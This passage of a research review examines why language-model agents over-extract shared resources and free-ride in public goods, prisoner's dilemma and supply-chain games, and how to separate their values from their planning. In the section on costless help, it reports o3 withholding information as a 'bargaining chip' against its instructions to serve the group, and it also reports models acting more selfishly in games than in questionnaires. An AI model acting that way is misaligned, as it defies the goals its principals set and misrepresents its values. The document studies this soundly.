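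*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) had GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each harvest a renewable resource alone for 100 steps. Both did worse than they could have, but GPT-4o-mini did so by letting the resource grow to its maximum and then taking too little. In GovSim, five copies of GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month. The presence of other fishers may explain the difference, but so may *BioBlue*'s setup, in which the resource recovered even after the agent had taken all of it and the prompts included a full history of actions and rewards.

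If an agent also drains the reserve when it is alone, the next step is to give it a forecast, for example that the reserve will be empty by round 14 at the current rate of withdrawal. The same prompt should include the regrowth rule and the length of the game or the chance that it continues. This condition is practical, since Bertolotti, Roman and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini agents forecasts of one to ten steps in *An LLM-enhanced Agent-Based Model of a Sustainability Game*. But their forecasts extended recent trends in a straight line, which would be too optimistic for a reserve whose regrowth slows as it empties.

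The three explanations predict different results if only one of them applies and the agent understands the forecast.

| Cause of the depletion | Alone | Alone, with a forecast | In a group, with a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited foresight | Drains it | Holds back | Holds back |
| Little weight on later rounds | Drains it | Drains it | Drains it |
| Expecting others to take too much | Holds back | Holds back | Drains it |

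Letting agents communicate would then help to test the last row. If agents hold back alone but drain the reserve in a group, agreeing on a limit should help those that drained it only because they distrusted the others. Agents have to make their forecasts before they talk, because they can also use the conversation to correct one another's arithmetic, as they could in the GovSim runs by Piatti and colleagues.

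## Games in which nothing carries over to the next round

An agent that drains a lake or an energy reserve may have misjudged how the resource regrows. Public goods games rule out this mistake because they have no stock to deplete. In each round, the players receive new money, keep some of it and put the rest into a common pot. The software multiplies the pot by a fixed factor and divides it equally among the players, whatever each put in. The next round starts with the same amounts and the same rules. If agents still fail to cooperate, limited foresight about a resource can't fully explain their failures.

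The rounds are not entirely separate, though, because players see what the others did and can respond to it. A player may therefore still need to think ahead about how the others will respond, rather than about how many fish will be left.

### What a contributed token earns

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of one model play 15 rounds of such a game. Each player receives 20 tokens a round, and the software multiplies the pot by 1.6. If all seven share one pot, a player who contributes *c* tokens is left with

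20 − *c* + 1.6 × (everyone's contributions) / 7.

A player who contributes a token gets back only 0.23 tokens. But if all seven players contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes.

Whether a selfish player should contribute depends on how the others will respond. Suppose the other six are programs that copy whatever the player contributed in the previous round. A player who contributes an extra token loses 0.77 tokens now but adds six to the next pot, which returns 1.37 to the player. Contributing is therefore worthwhile at any discount factor above 0.56. If the six programs ignore what the player does, contributing is never worthwhile, however patient the player is.

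The game also lets players punish free-riders, who contribute little and benefit from what others put in. At the start of each round, every player joins one of two groups, each with its own pot. In only one of the groups, members can spend tokens on one another after contributing. Each token spent either gives the recipient one token or takes away three. A free-rider among six full contributors gains about 15 tokens, so if each of the six spent one token on punishment, the free-rider would lose 18, more than the gain.

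The players can't talk. They see anonymous records of up to five earlier rounds, with the players' numbers reshuffled each time, so nobody can build a reputation or target a particular free-rider across rounds. The prompts printed in the paper give the current round's number but don't say which round is the last. They also don't give the players a goal, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues wanted to see what the models would do without one.

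### Conventional and reasoning models

The players also get 20 tokens a round for sanctions and keep what they don't spend. Full cooperation therefore earns each player 52 tokens a round, and universal free-riding earns 40. The table counts a player as free-riding in any round where it contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free-riding | Choice of the group with sanctions | Earnings per round |
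|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% | 39.8 |

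The top four, all conventional models, each contributed more on average than any of the reasoning models below them. People in the experiment that inspired the game contributed 18.3 tokens, close to Llama's figure.

The reasoning models did not all free-ride to the same extent. o1-mini's contributions fell to nothing over time, but o3-mini at low and medium effort mostly kept giving about half its tokens, whatever happened in the game. o3-mini's average contribution also rose with the effort setting, the opposite of what we would expect if longer reasoning caused free-riding. That trend is weak evidence, because the researchers could afford only one run each of o3-mini at high effort and o1-preview, compared with five for the others.

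At high effort, o3-mini had low earnings for a different reason. Contributions of 12.6 tokens should have brought each player about 47.5 tokens a round, roughly ten more than they earned. Rewards don't change the players' total, because the giver loses exactly what the recipient gains, so the missing tokens must have been lost to punishment.

The models had to justify each choice. In the group without sanctions, o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". It also wrote that others usually gave about ten tokens and were unlikely to give more without sanctions. The passage printed in the paper does not mention that they might give less.

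Llama's stated reason for contributing all 20 tokens was that this would raise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". That reason alone is mistaken, because each token returns less than a quarter of its value to the giver. Llama also cited the chance to influence how others would reward it. A cooperative choice is therefore not necessarily far-sighted.

It is also hard to call the free-riders short-sighted when the prompt states no goal. The two kinds of model may have inferred different goals, one to maximise its own tokens and the other to help the group. Stating the goal in the prompt would test this.

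### Is reasoning responsible?

The models in the table differ in much more than their reasoning training. A better test compares the same model with and without reasoning, but such tests have produced conflicting results.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Three open models with 32 to 72 billion parameters cooperated every time when they had to answer directly. When they reasoned step by step first, Llama-70B defected almost every time, and the two Qwen models on average moved most of the way towards defection, but their results varied widely between runs. A small Llama model defected with or without reasoning. The larger models' cooperation without reasoning depended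 on how the game was presented, not on its payoffs, so it probably wasn't a considered response to the incentives.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found that thinking had almost no effect on cooperation. The study covers 25 models and ten cooperation games, three of them public goods games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.3 per cent of cases, and its thinking version in 39.8 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 28.5 per cent of cases, and its thinking version in 26.5 per cent. But the ordinary versions also wrote some text while deciding, so Affonso mostly compared shorter with longer reasoning. Going from no reasoning to some may have a larger effect.

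A model's developer predicted how often it cooperated better than its reasoning ability did. The four strongest Claude models cooperated 69 to 72 per cent of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro 56 per cent. OpenAI's small models became less cooperative with each generation, from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, but the larger GPT-5.4 reached 48.4 per cent. *Corrupted by Reasoning* tested five reasoning models, all from OpenAI, so it can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of OpenAI's training.

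Affonso's numbers for the strongest models are rough, because these models played each fixed program only once per game and never played one another. The pattern over the ten rounds is still informative, because the prompt announced the number of rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 per cent of first rounds and more than half the time in each later round up to the ninth, but never in the tenth.

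A selfish player with good foresight would cooperate with a partner who reciprocates until the last round, then defect. In Affonso's basic prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 5 while the other player gets nothing. Tit-for-tat is a program that cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Against it, cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32 points, compared with 30 for always cooperating and 14 for always defecting.

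GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated, even after its opponent had just done so. This does no harm against a program that always defects, but it is a poor strategy against tit-for-tat. The model's experience would not have corrected it, because tit-for-tat answers each defection with another. If an agent keeps defecting because it expects no cooperation, tit-for-tat will defect from the second round on, just like a program that always defects, and so appear to confirm the agent's expectation.

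Other recent reasoning models respond to how their partners play. In a repeated game in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 averaged a cooperation score of 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate ones. The free-riding seen in early 2025 is therefore not a general property of reasoning models. A model can reciprocate without forecasting what its partner will do, so these results do not show why the newer models cooperate.

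### Guessing what others will guess

GovSim's test of beliefs checked only whether a model assumed equal catches. Economists use level-k reasoning to describe in more detail what players expect of one another. Suppose several people each pick a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and picks 50 on average. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 and picks two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects the others to pick 33.3 and picks 22.2, and a level-3 player picks 14.8. With unlimited steps the answer is 0, but people pick about 37 on average.

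Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, gave this task to Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. The larger models generally chose lower numbers, as if they reasoned further, with two exceptions. One was the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, which chose 44.44 at every temperature. Counting from 50, this is less than one step of reasoning. But it is exactly two steps from 100, the highest number allowed, since 100 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 44.44. The same answer can imply different levels of reasoning, depending on where the player started. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) identifies the same weakness in many standard games, where different levels can lead to the same choice.

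Teo also had groups of four play a ten-round public goods game. In the human study used for comparison, people reduced their contributions by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size. When the prompt announced the last round, the largest model still contributed in that round at all but one temperature setting. Teo concludes that each model recalls a fixed level of reasoning for a type of game and doesn't revise its beliefs as it plays.

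The flat contributions are weak evidence for that conclusion. People typically give less over time when others give less than they hoped, but such shortfalls may be rare among copies of one model. The last-round results are more convincing, though they may not apply to stronger models, since Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating in that round.

Teo tested the effect of expectations by varying the average contribution that the prompt attributed to the other players. For each extra token from the others, the largest model gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more, depending on the temperature. That range is close to the one for people who match others' contributions. A model with 1.5 billion parameters gave only 0.12 to 0.23 more. Lowering expectations of others is therefore enough to make at least the largest model contribute less. The test can't show whether the expectations the model forms by itself are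 right.

Researchers can also try to infer those expectations from choices. Abels and colleagues cite *Escaping the Nash trap*, in which Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026) inferred what models seem to assume about their opponents' reasoning. They used normal-form games, in which both players choose at the same time from a table of payoffs. A player may choose differently depending on whether it expects a careless or a careful opponent, so researchers can use its choices across many tables to infer which it expects. This generally works only if they also know what the player wants, because a generous player and a pessimistic selfish one may make the same choice.

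### Sound self-interest or a mistaken forecast?

If reasoning models are good at predicting others, their free-riding looks more like a deliberate pursuit of their own payoff. Kader and Lee (2024), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, fitted level-k and related behavioral models to play in three classic games. The reasoning models, including o1, predicted and adapted to others better than conventional ones and often did as well as people or better. *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (2025), which tested 22 models, found o1 and o3-mini among the leaders in most games. Both belong to model families that contributed little to the pot. But predicting an opponent's choice is easier than predicting how six players will react over many rounds.

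The poor earnings of o1-mini's groups don't show that any one agent made a mistake. The groups earned slightly less than if nobody had ever contributed or punished anyone, and 8 tokens a round less than GPT-4o's, so the agents' forecasts may seem mistaken. But a single o1-mini agent could not have made its six companions behave like GPT-4o. If they would have free-ridden whatever it did, its pessimism was correct, and it would have lost 0.77 tokens for each token it contributed.

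*Corrupted by Reasoning* can't settle the question, because the researchers didn't ask the agents to predict one another's contributions. Researchers could put a single agent in a group with six programs, tell it to maximise its own earnings and ask it each round to predict what the programs will contribute. In some games the programs would copy the agent's last contribution, and in others they would ignore it. A selfish agent with good forecasts would learn to contribute only when the programs copy it. If an agent free-rode in both kinds of game because its forecasts were wrong, its predictions would show the mistake. Researchers could also check these predictions against the model's internal activity, as *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) does for beliefs about an opponent's strategy.

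Some evidence suggests that models can play selfishly even without mispredicting their partner. Abels and colleagues told models what their partner would do in a public goods game, and two of the three models still left the partner with little in the last round.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

A purely self-interested agent has no reason to refuse help when it loses nothing by helping. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested this case with ten copies of one model over 20 rounds. Each agent holds some of 100 pieces of information and needs pieces from others to complete its tasks. Sending a piece carries no penalty, and the sender keeps a copy. Every agent is prompted to maximise the whole group's revenue and to cooperate.

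Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to find out what went wrong. The software either sent all the requests, leaving the agents to answer them, or answered all the requests, leaving the agents to send them. In both cases, the agents still had to submit finished tasks. The table shows completed tasks as a share of the number achieved with perfect play.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
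|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

o3 could do its own tasks almost perfectly but mostly failed to help others. This can't be impatience, because withholding a piece brings no immediate gain, nor can it be a misjudgement about a shrinking resource, because nothing is used up. Reasoning training isn't a sufficient explanation either, since Gemini-2.5-Pro is a reasoning model too and did best.

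The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. It answered 95 per cent of requests in the ordinary game, but it completed far fewer tasks when requests were automated, which should have made its work easier. The automated requests may have overwhelmed or confused it, so its low score isn't clear evidence that it was unwilling to help.

The private notes that the agents wrote each round suggest a reason for o3's low output. Bargaining or explicit withholding appeared in 39 per cent of o3's notes, and in none of those by Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". It seems to have treated the game as a market in which others would help only in exchange for something. A bonus of a tenth of a task's value for each piece sent almost tripled o3's output, to about half the maximum. This may have worked because o3 gave weight to its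 own earnings despite the instructions, or because the bonus made bargaining pointless. A plain instruction to answer requests also raised output, by 83 per cent.

Under the rules, o3's bargaining was a mistake, because unconditional sharing was best for the group. But o3 may have correctly predicted how the other nine players would behave, since they were also o3.

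## Estimating values and planning from the same choices

Most of the experiments so far try to separate values, expectations and foresight by changing the game. Abels and colleagues instead use a statistical model, the Preference-Behavior Model, to analyze many choices by one language model and estimate both what it values and how well it plans. They found that three mid-sized models gave much less weight to another player and to the environment in games than in questionnaires. The study is less informative about short-sightedness because it does not report how heavily the models discounted the future or how often they failed to plan.

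### Values, planning and noise

The Preference-Behavior Model assumes that an agent scores the possible outcomes of a game with a utility function:

utility = *m* × [(1 − *a*) × own payoff + *a* × partner's payoff] − *q* × payoff gap + *e* × environmental outcome

The sizes of *m*, *q* and *e* add up to 1, so they express relative priorities. If *a* is 0, the agent counts only its own payoff, and if *a* is 0.5, it counts both players' payoffs equally. The agent prefers a smaller gap between the two payoffs if *q* is positive and a larger one if *q* is negative. The environmental outcome is a separate score shown in the prompt that never adds to anyone's earnings.

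Five other parameters describe how the agent turns these values into choices:

- The discount factor, δ, reduces the weight of each later round.
- The one-step probability, ω, is the chance that the agent considers only the current round when it makes a decision.
- The precision sets how reliably the agent picks the option with the highest score.
- The repetition bias makes the agent more or less likely to repeat its previous choice.
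- The lapse rate, ε, is the chance that the agent picks at random.

The agent has 11 options in each round, from 0 to 10 tokens. The probability that it picks a particular one is

(1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(full) + ω × P(one step)] + ε / 11.

P(full) is the probability of that choice if the agent plans to the end of the game, and P(one step) is the probability if it considers only the current round. Precision and repetition bias affect both probabilities. For example, at a precision of 20, an agent that cares only about its own payoff is about seven times as likely to choose an option as to choose another that earns it one token less.

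A computer then tries many combinations of parameter values and calculates how likely the language model's actual choices would be under each one. It gives more weight to combinations that make those choices more likely, but also accounts for assumptions the researchers made in advance, called priors. The result is a range of plausible values for each parameter.

### The same catch for different reasons

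In the study's common-pool game, two players share a stock of up to 25 units. Each round, both receive ten tokens and choose how many to use for extraction. Each token used takes one unit from the stock, and players keep their unused tokens. Extraction pays more when the stock is large and less when both players extract heavily.

Consider a two-round game within the range that the study covers. The stock starts full and regrows by 10 units a round, up to the limit. The partner always puts in 4 tokens. A player who puts in *x* tokens when the stock is *S* earns

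10 + *x* × (0.328 × *S* − 2.2 − 0.3 × *x*).

If the player puts in 6 tokens, the two of them take exactly what regrows. Putting in more earns extra in round one but leaves a smaller stock for round two.

| Tokens put in, round one | Earned in round one | Most the player can earn in round two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 35.2 | 40.0 | 75.2 |
| 7 | 37.3 | 36.7 | 74.0 |
| 8 | 38.8 | 33.8 | 72.6 |
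| 9 | 39.7 | 30.9 | 70.6 |
| 10 | 40.0 | 28.3 | 68.3 |

A player who considers both rounds and doesn't discount puts in 6 tokens, while one who considers only the current round puts in 10, because 40 is more than 35.2. But a player who considers both rounds and has a discount factor below about 0.11 also puts in 10, so a choice of 10 doesn't distinguish between the last two kinds of player.

Repeating the game can help distinguish a player's values from its planning. A player with a discount factor between about 0.31 and 0.51 puts in 8 tokens every time, whereas a player who plans ahead only some of the time sometimes puts in 6 and sometimes 10. If a player puts in 10 every time, either its discount factor or its planning could still explain the choice.

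Values can also be mistaken for planning. A player who considers only the current round but values each unit left in the stock at more than 2.1 tokens puts in 6 tokens, just like the patient player who cares only about money. They differ in round two, where the patient player puts in 10 tokens because there is no later round to protect, while the player who values the stock puts in 6 again. Varying the number of rounds and the environmental stakes, as Abels and colleagues do, therefore helps to separate values from planning.

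Small differences in patience are harder to detect. Every discount factor above about 0.65 leads to the same choice in this game, so we couldn't use it to tell 0.90 from 0.95, a difference that mattered in the energy study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. Combining many games with different break-even points can narrow the range of possible discount factors.

### Three models and a partner that follows a known rule

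The study tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, mid-sized models that the researchers could run on their own computers. Each played three games of one to five rounds with a scripted partner:

- In the public goods game, players choose how much to contribute, as in the versions described earlier.
- In the collective-risk game, players who together contribute less than a threshold may lose part of what they kept.
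- In the common-pool game, players extract from the stock described above.

For each game, the researchers generated 500 scenarios with different payoffs, numbers of rounds and partners. They ran 100 of the scenarios ten times and the rest once, or 1,400 runs per game for each model and set of instructions. Each set of instructions assigned the agent one of 24 personas with specified values, such as caring about its own payoff or the environment, except for a control set that didn't mention what to value.

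Some partners always make the same choice, some copy the agent's last choice, and others punish the agent for a round if it contributes too little or extracts too much. The prompt discloses the partner's rule, and the analysis uses that rule to calculate the outcome of each choice. This holds the agent's expectations about its partner fixed as long as the agent believes and uses the rule. An agent that ignored the rule and expected to be exploited could still look selfish or impatient in the analysis.

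The games also differ in how much they can reveal about planning. In one version of the common-pool game, the return on extraction doesn't depend on the size of the stock, and players keep earning at the same rate even after the stock collapses. An agent that cares only about money therefore isn't being short-sighted if it empties the stock, unless its partner responds to that choice. The same is true of withholding contributions in the public goods game.

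### Generous in questionnaires, selfish in games

Besides playing the games, the models answered questionnaires consisting of 15 sets of choices, such as how to divide tokens with a passive recipient or whether to keep tokens or give them to an environmental cause. Abels and colleagues fitted the same utility function to these choices, but left out discounting, one-step planning and repetition because the questions had no later rounds.

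In the control condition, all three models gave about equal weight to their own and the recipient's payoff in the questionnaires, but almost no weight to the partner's payoff in all three games. They gave the environment high weight in the questionnaires and much less in the games, with weights close to zero for all three models in the common-pool game and for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game. The payoff gap had little influence in either setting.

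The difference in *a*, the weight on the partner's payoff, is large enough to reverse a decision. Suppose each token contributed to the public good returns 0.6 tokens to the giver and 0.9 to the partner, so the giver loses 0.4 tokens. An agent that cares only about the two payoffs should contribute everything when *a* is above about 0.31 and nothing when it is below. An agent that plays as its questionnaire answers suggest would contribute everything, whereas one with an *a* near zero would contribute nothing.

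The researchers also used the questionnaire estimates to predict what the models would do in the last round of each game. In every game, all three models earned more for themselves than predicted. In the public goods game, Muse and Qwen also left their partners with much less than predicted. No later round remained, so neither impatience nor a failure to plan ahead can explain these choices, and the agents knew the partner's rule. The last rounds are therefore fairly strong evidence that the models gave less weight to the partner and the environment than their questionnaire answers suggested. But an agent that cares about neither can still be very patient about its own income.

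A low weight on the environment needn't lead to depletion, either. In the common-pool game, each token returns less when both players extract heavily and, in one version, when the stock is smaller. An agent that cares only about its own earnings may therefore limit its extraction.

The gap between questionnaires and games may have several causes other than the strategic setting. Models may be more generous to a passive recipient than to a partner that mechanically follows a rule. Giving tokens to a charity or retiring emission permits has a clearer environmental purpose than raising a score in experimental units. The questionnaires also used low reasoning effort, while the paper doesn't state the reasoning effort for the games. Playing the games at the same reasoning effort and changing only the description of the partner would show how much these differences matter.

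Other studies also found that what a model appears to value depends on how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared the values models endorsed in the abstract with their choices in concrete scenarios. The two matched much better when models could answer the abstract questions neutrally, but the correlation fell to about zero or below when they could answer neutrally in the scenarios. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) found that models' preferences predicted the advice they gave but did not consistently predict how well they performed tasks. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), models looked far more patient than people in a standard questionnaire about money. That patience may not carry over to other tasks either, so it would be risky to infer from it that an agent will protect a fishery.

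The researchers chose the personas' values themselves, so the method's estimates can be checked against them. The method separated strong instructions quite well. In the games, estimates of *a* averaged 0.05 for personas told to care only about their own payoff and 0.93 for those told to care only about the other player's. It was much worse at finer distinctions. Estimates of the material weight, *m*, averaged 0.47 for personas meant to have a weight of one third and 0.48 for those meant to have a weight of one half.

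One persona was instructed to have the sole priority of doing what was best for the environment. Its estimated environmental weight was 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool game. This instruction was evidently not enough to make the models play as if only the environment mattered. The lower weight in the common-pool game could mean that the models cared less about the stock, but they may also have misjudged how extraction would affect it.

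### The missing estimates of patience

The discount factor and the one-step probability would be the most interesting numbers for a study of short-termism. The paper and its supplement give definitions and priors for both, but no estimates. The study therefore doesn't show whether Gemma, Muse or Qwen was impatient, or how often they looked only one round ahead.

The priors were chosen before the model was fitted to any choices, so their averages, 0.8 for the discount factor and 0.2 for the one-step probability, are not a substitute for fitted estimates. The researchers considered poor planning possible but unlikely, and assigned a 1 in 16 chance to a discount factor below 0.5 and the same chance to a one-step probability above 0.5.

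The predictive tests provide only indirect evidence. Abels and colleagues fitted their model to some scenarios and used it to predict choices in others. It predicted better than a model that estimated the agent's values but assumed that the agent planned perfectly and almost always chose the best option. That simpler model leaves out discounting, one-step planning, repetition, lapses and nearly all the noise, so the improvement might come mostly from allowing agents to make random errors. Setting the discount factor to 1 and the one-step probability to 0, while keeping the rest of the model, would show how much imperfect planning contributes.

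### Many values fit the same behaviour

Even if the estimates were available, they would depend on assumptions that the choices can't confirm. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The paper proves that any reward function can produce any behaviour if paired with a suitable planner.

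The player who puts in 6 tokens in round one and 10 in round two may want money and plan well. Alternatively, the player may consider only the current round and like putting in those amounts in those rounds. The player may even want to earn as little as possible but consistently choose the worst way to do so. All three explanations predict exactly the same choices, so watching the player for longer wouldn't show which is right.

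Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. A description of what a player does can be turned into a one-step explanation with very little extra information, by adding that the player gets a reward for doing exactly that. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of human wants and biases needs much more information, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong explanation. They also show that reversing both the wants and the planner gives an explanation of about the same complexity.

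This part of the argument may matter less here, because it relies on human biases being complicated, and a few weights on tokens are much simpler to describe than everything a person cares about. But the basic result applies to language models as well as people. Researchers need some assumptions about what an agent could want or how it could go wrong, and they can't get these from observing its behaviour alone.

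Economists have a similar result for discount factors. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) explains that researchers can't infer a person's discount factor from choices unless they restrict what the person might value. For any discount factor from 0 to below 1, some set of values would produce the observed choices. Many researchers therefore assume a plausible number, such as 0.95.

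One way around this is to compare choices at different distances from the end of the game. In the last round, an agent has no future to consider, so its choices show how it values immediate outcomes. If those values were the same one round earlier, the difference between its choices in the two rounds shows how much it cared about the future. Abbring and Daljord prove that, under certain conditions, comparing the last two rounds leaves at most one possible discount factor. Comparing situations in a game without an end can leave several, such as 0.34 and 0.95 in one of their examples.

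Liu and Lin (2026), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions*, consider the case where researchers don't observe the end of the decision process. In their example, a firm decides whether to repair a machine that is either in good condition or worn. With only two dates, every discount factor fits the data. Adding a third date recovers the true factor of 0.80, even though the machine's value after that date is unknown. But if the firm's choices don't change from one date to the next, every factor still fits, however many dates researchers observe.

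### How far the study's assumptions can be trusted

Abels and colleagues get past the identification problem mainly by limiting what an agent can value. Their utility function doesn't include a preference for a particular number of tokens, which rules out the odd explanation of the player who puts in 6 and then 10. This restriction is sensible in a game about money and a shared stock, but it also excludes motives that language models might well have, such as following a fairness rule or punishing a selfish partner. If an agent acts on one of these, the method has to treat the resulting choices as noise or attribute them to a value it does include. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2025) shows that weaker assumptions, such as that payoffs rise steadily with some variable, can sometimes identify a discount factor. An estimate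 based on such assumptions would be a useful check.

The short games with a known last round are a better-supported part of the design because they use the comparison economists recommend. They still require the agent's values to stay the same throughout the game, which would not be true of an agent that becomes less generous after its partner punishes it.

The method also assumes that an agent's errors are random and that it chooses better options more often. This assumption matters because, as Abbring and Daljord point out, with almost no restrictions on the unexplained part of people's choices, the data can't rule out any discount factor. Language models may not err this way, since a model that misreads a prompt can make the same mistake every time. The method would then tend to treat the consistent mistake as a value.

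The agents may also misunderstand the rules. The analysis calculates the consequences of each choice exactly, so it allows for an agent that ignores later rounds but not for one that considers them and misjudges the regrowth. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that standard methods for inferring values aren't robust to wrong assumptions about either the discount factor or how actions change the situation. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) found that even a small error in either can be a problem, whereas a wrong estimate of how noisy the choices are does much less harm. These results are a good reason to estimate the discount factor instead of assuming that agents are perfectly patient, and to ask the agents what stock they expect next round, since a wrong belief about regrowth could distort all the other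 estimates.

The model also uses a single discount factor for every delay. Some agents, like many people, may care much more about the current round than the next, but only slightly more about the next round than the one after it. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the behaviour of such agents generally doesn't reveal enough about their preferences to determine what they should do.

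Finally, the priors favour good planning, so when a choice could reflect either low concern for the environment or a failure to look ahead, the method tends to attribute it to low concern. This could have lowered the environmental weights in the longer common-pool games, but it can't explain the gap in the last rounds, where planning makes no difference.

Parameters fitted in one game usually predicted a model's choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the model followed its persona perfectly. This is the best evidence that the estimates capture something real. But the researchers transferred the estimates of values and planning together, so estimates that confused the two could have predicted the choices just as well. The researchers acknowledge that fitting both at once doesn't establish a unique way to separate them.

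New personas could test the separation. The existing ones describe what an agent should value but not how patient it should be, so they provide no intended discount factor to compare with the estimate. Researchers could tell one agent to count each later round 40 per cent as much as the one before, and another to consider only the current round. In the two-round pool above, the first agent should put in 8 tokens and the second 10. If the method works, it should estimate a discount factor of about 0.4 for the first agent and a one-step probability near 1 for the second.

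## Tasks in which actions take effect after a delay

An agent can give weight to later rounds and still lose track of the delayed effects of its earlier actions. Inventory tasks test for this fairly directly, because the agent orders goods that arrive days or weeks later and only has to keep costs low, without holding back for the sake of others. Language models have mostly done worse at these tasks than a simple rule, although some recent ones come close to it and several do better than people.

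### Ordering the same beer four times

The beer game is a classroom exercise from the 1960s in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, they receive a delivery, ship what their customer has ordered and decide how much to order from the next firm up the chain (the factory decides how much to brew). In a common version, an order takes two weeks to reach the supplier and the goods take another two weeks to arrive. Players pay $0.50 a week for each case in stock and $1 a week for each case they owe a customer, but nothing for the beer itself.

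Suppose a shop sells 4 cases a week and its manager aims to keep 12 in stock. Deliveries take four weeks, so another 16 cases are normally on the way. In week 1, the usual 4 cases arrive but customers buy 12, which leaves 4 on the shelf. From week 2, customers go back to buying 4. At the end of week 1, the manager orders the usual 4 cases plus 8 to refill the shelf, but these won't arrive until week 5. In week 2, the shelf still holds only 4 cases. A manager who remembers the 8 extra cases on order will order 4, but one who looks only at the shelf will order 12 again.

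| Week | Customers buy | Careful manager: stock, then order | Forgetful manager: stock, then order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4, orders 12 | 4, orders 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 4, orders 4 | 4, orders 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 4, orders 4 | 4, orders 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 4, orders 4 | 4, orders 12 |
| 5 | 4 | 12, orders 4 | 12, orders 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 12, orders 4 | 20, orders 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 12, orders 4 | 28, orders 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 12, orders 4 | 36, orders 0 |

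The forgetful manager has ordered the missing 8 cases four times. The shop then orders nothing until week 15, and by week 18 its shelf is empty, although customers have bought 4 cases every week since week 2. Its supplier sees orders jump to 12 and then fall to zero, and if the supplier makes the same mistake, its own orders will swing even more. This increase in swings along the supply chain is called the bullwhip effect. Researchers often measure it by dividing the variance of a firm's orders by the variance of customer demand.

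The careful manager follows an order-up-to rule, adding the stock to the goods on the way, subtracting anything owed to customers, and ordering enough to bring the total up to a fixed target, here 28 cases.

Impatience can't explain the forgetful manager's mistake. The second order of 12 cases delivers nothing before week 6, when the shop already has enough, so the extra 8 cases do no good in any week, and no discount factor would make them worth ordering. The mistake therefore doesn't quite fit the definition of short-sighted behaviour, which involves an immediate gain, but it is a very clear case of limited foresight.

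People make this mistake too. In Sterman's 1989 beer-game experiment, the usual baseline, players counted on average only 34 per cent of the goods on the way, according to the estimates that Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) use for comparison in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*.

### Do language models forget what they have ordered?

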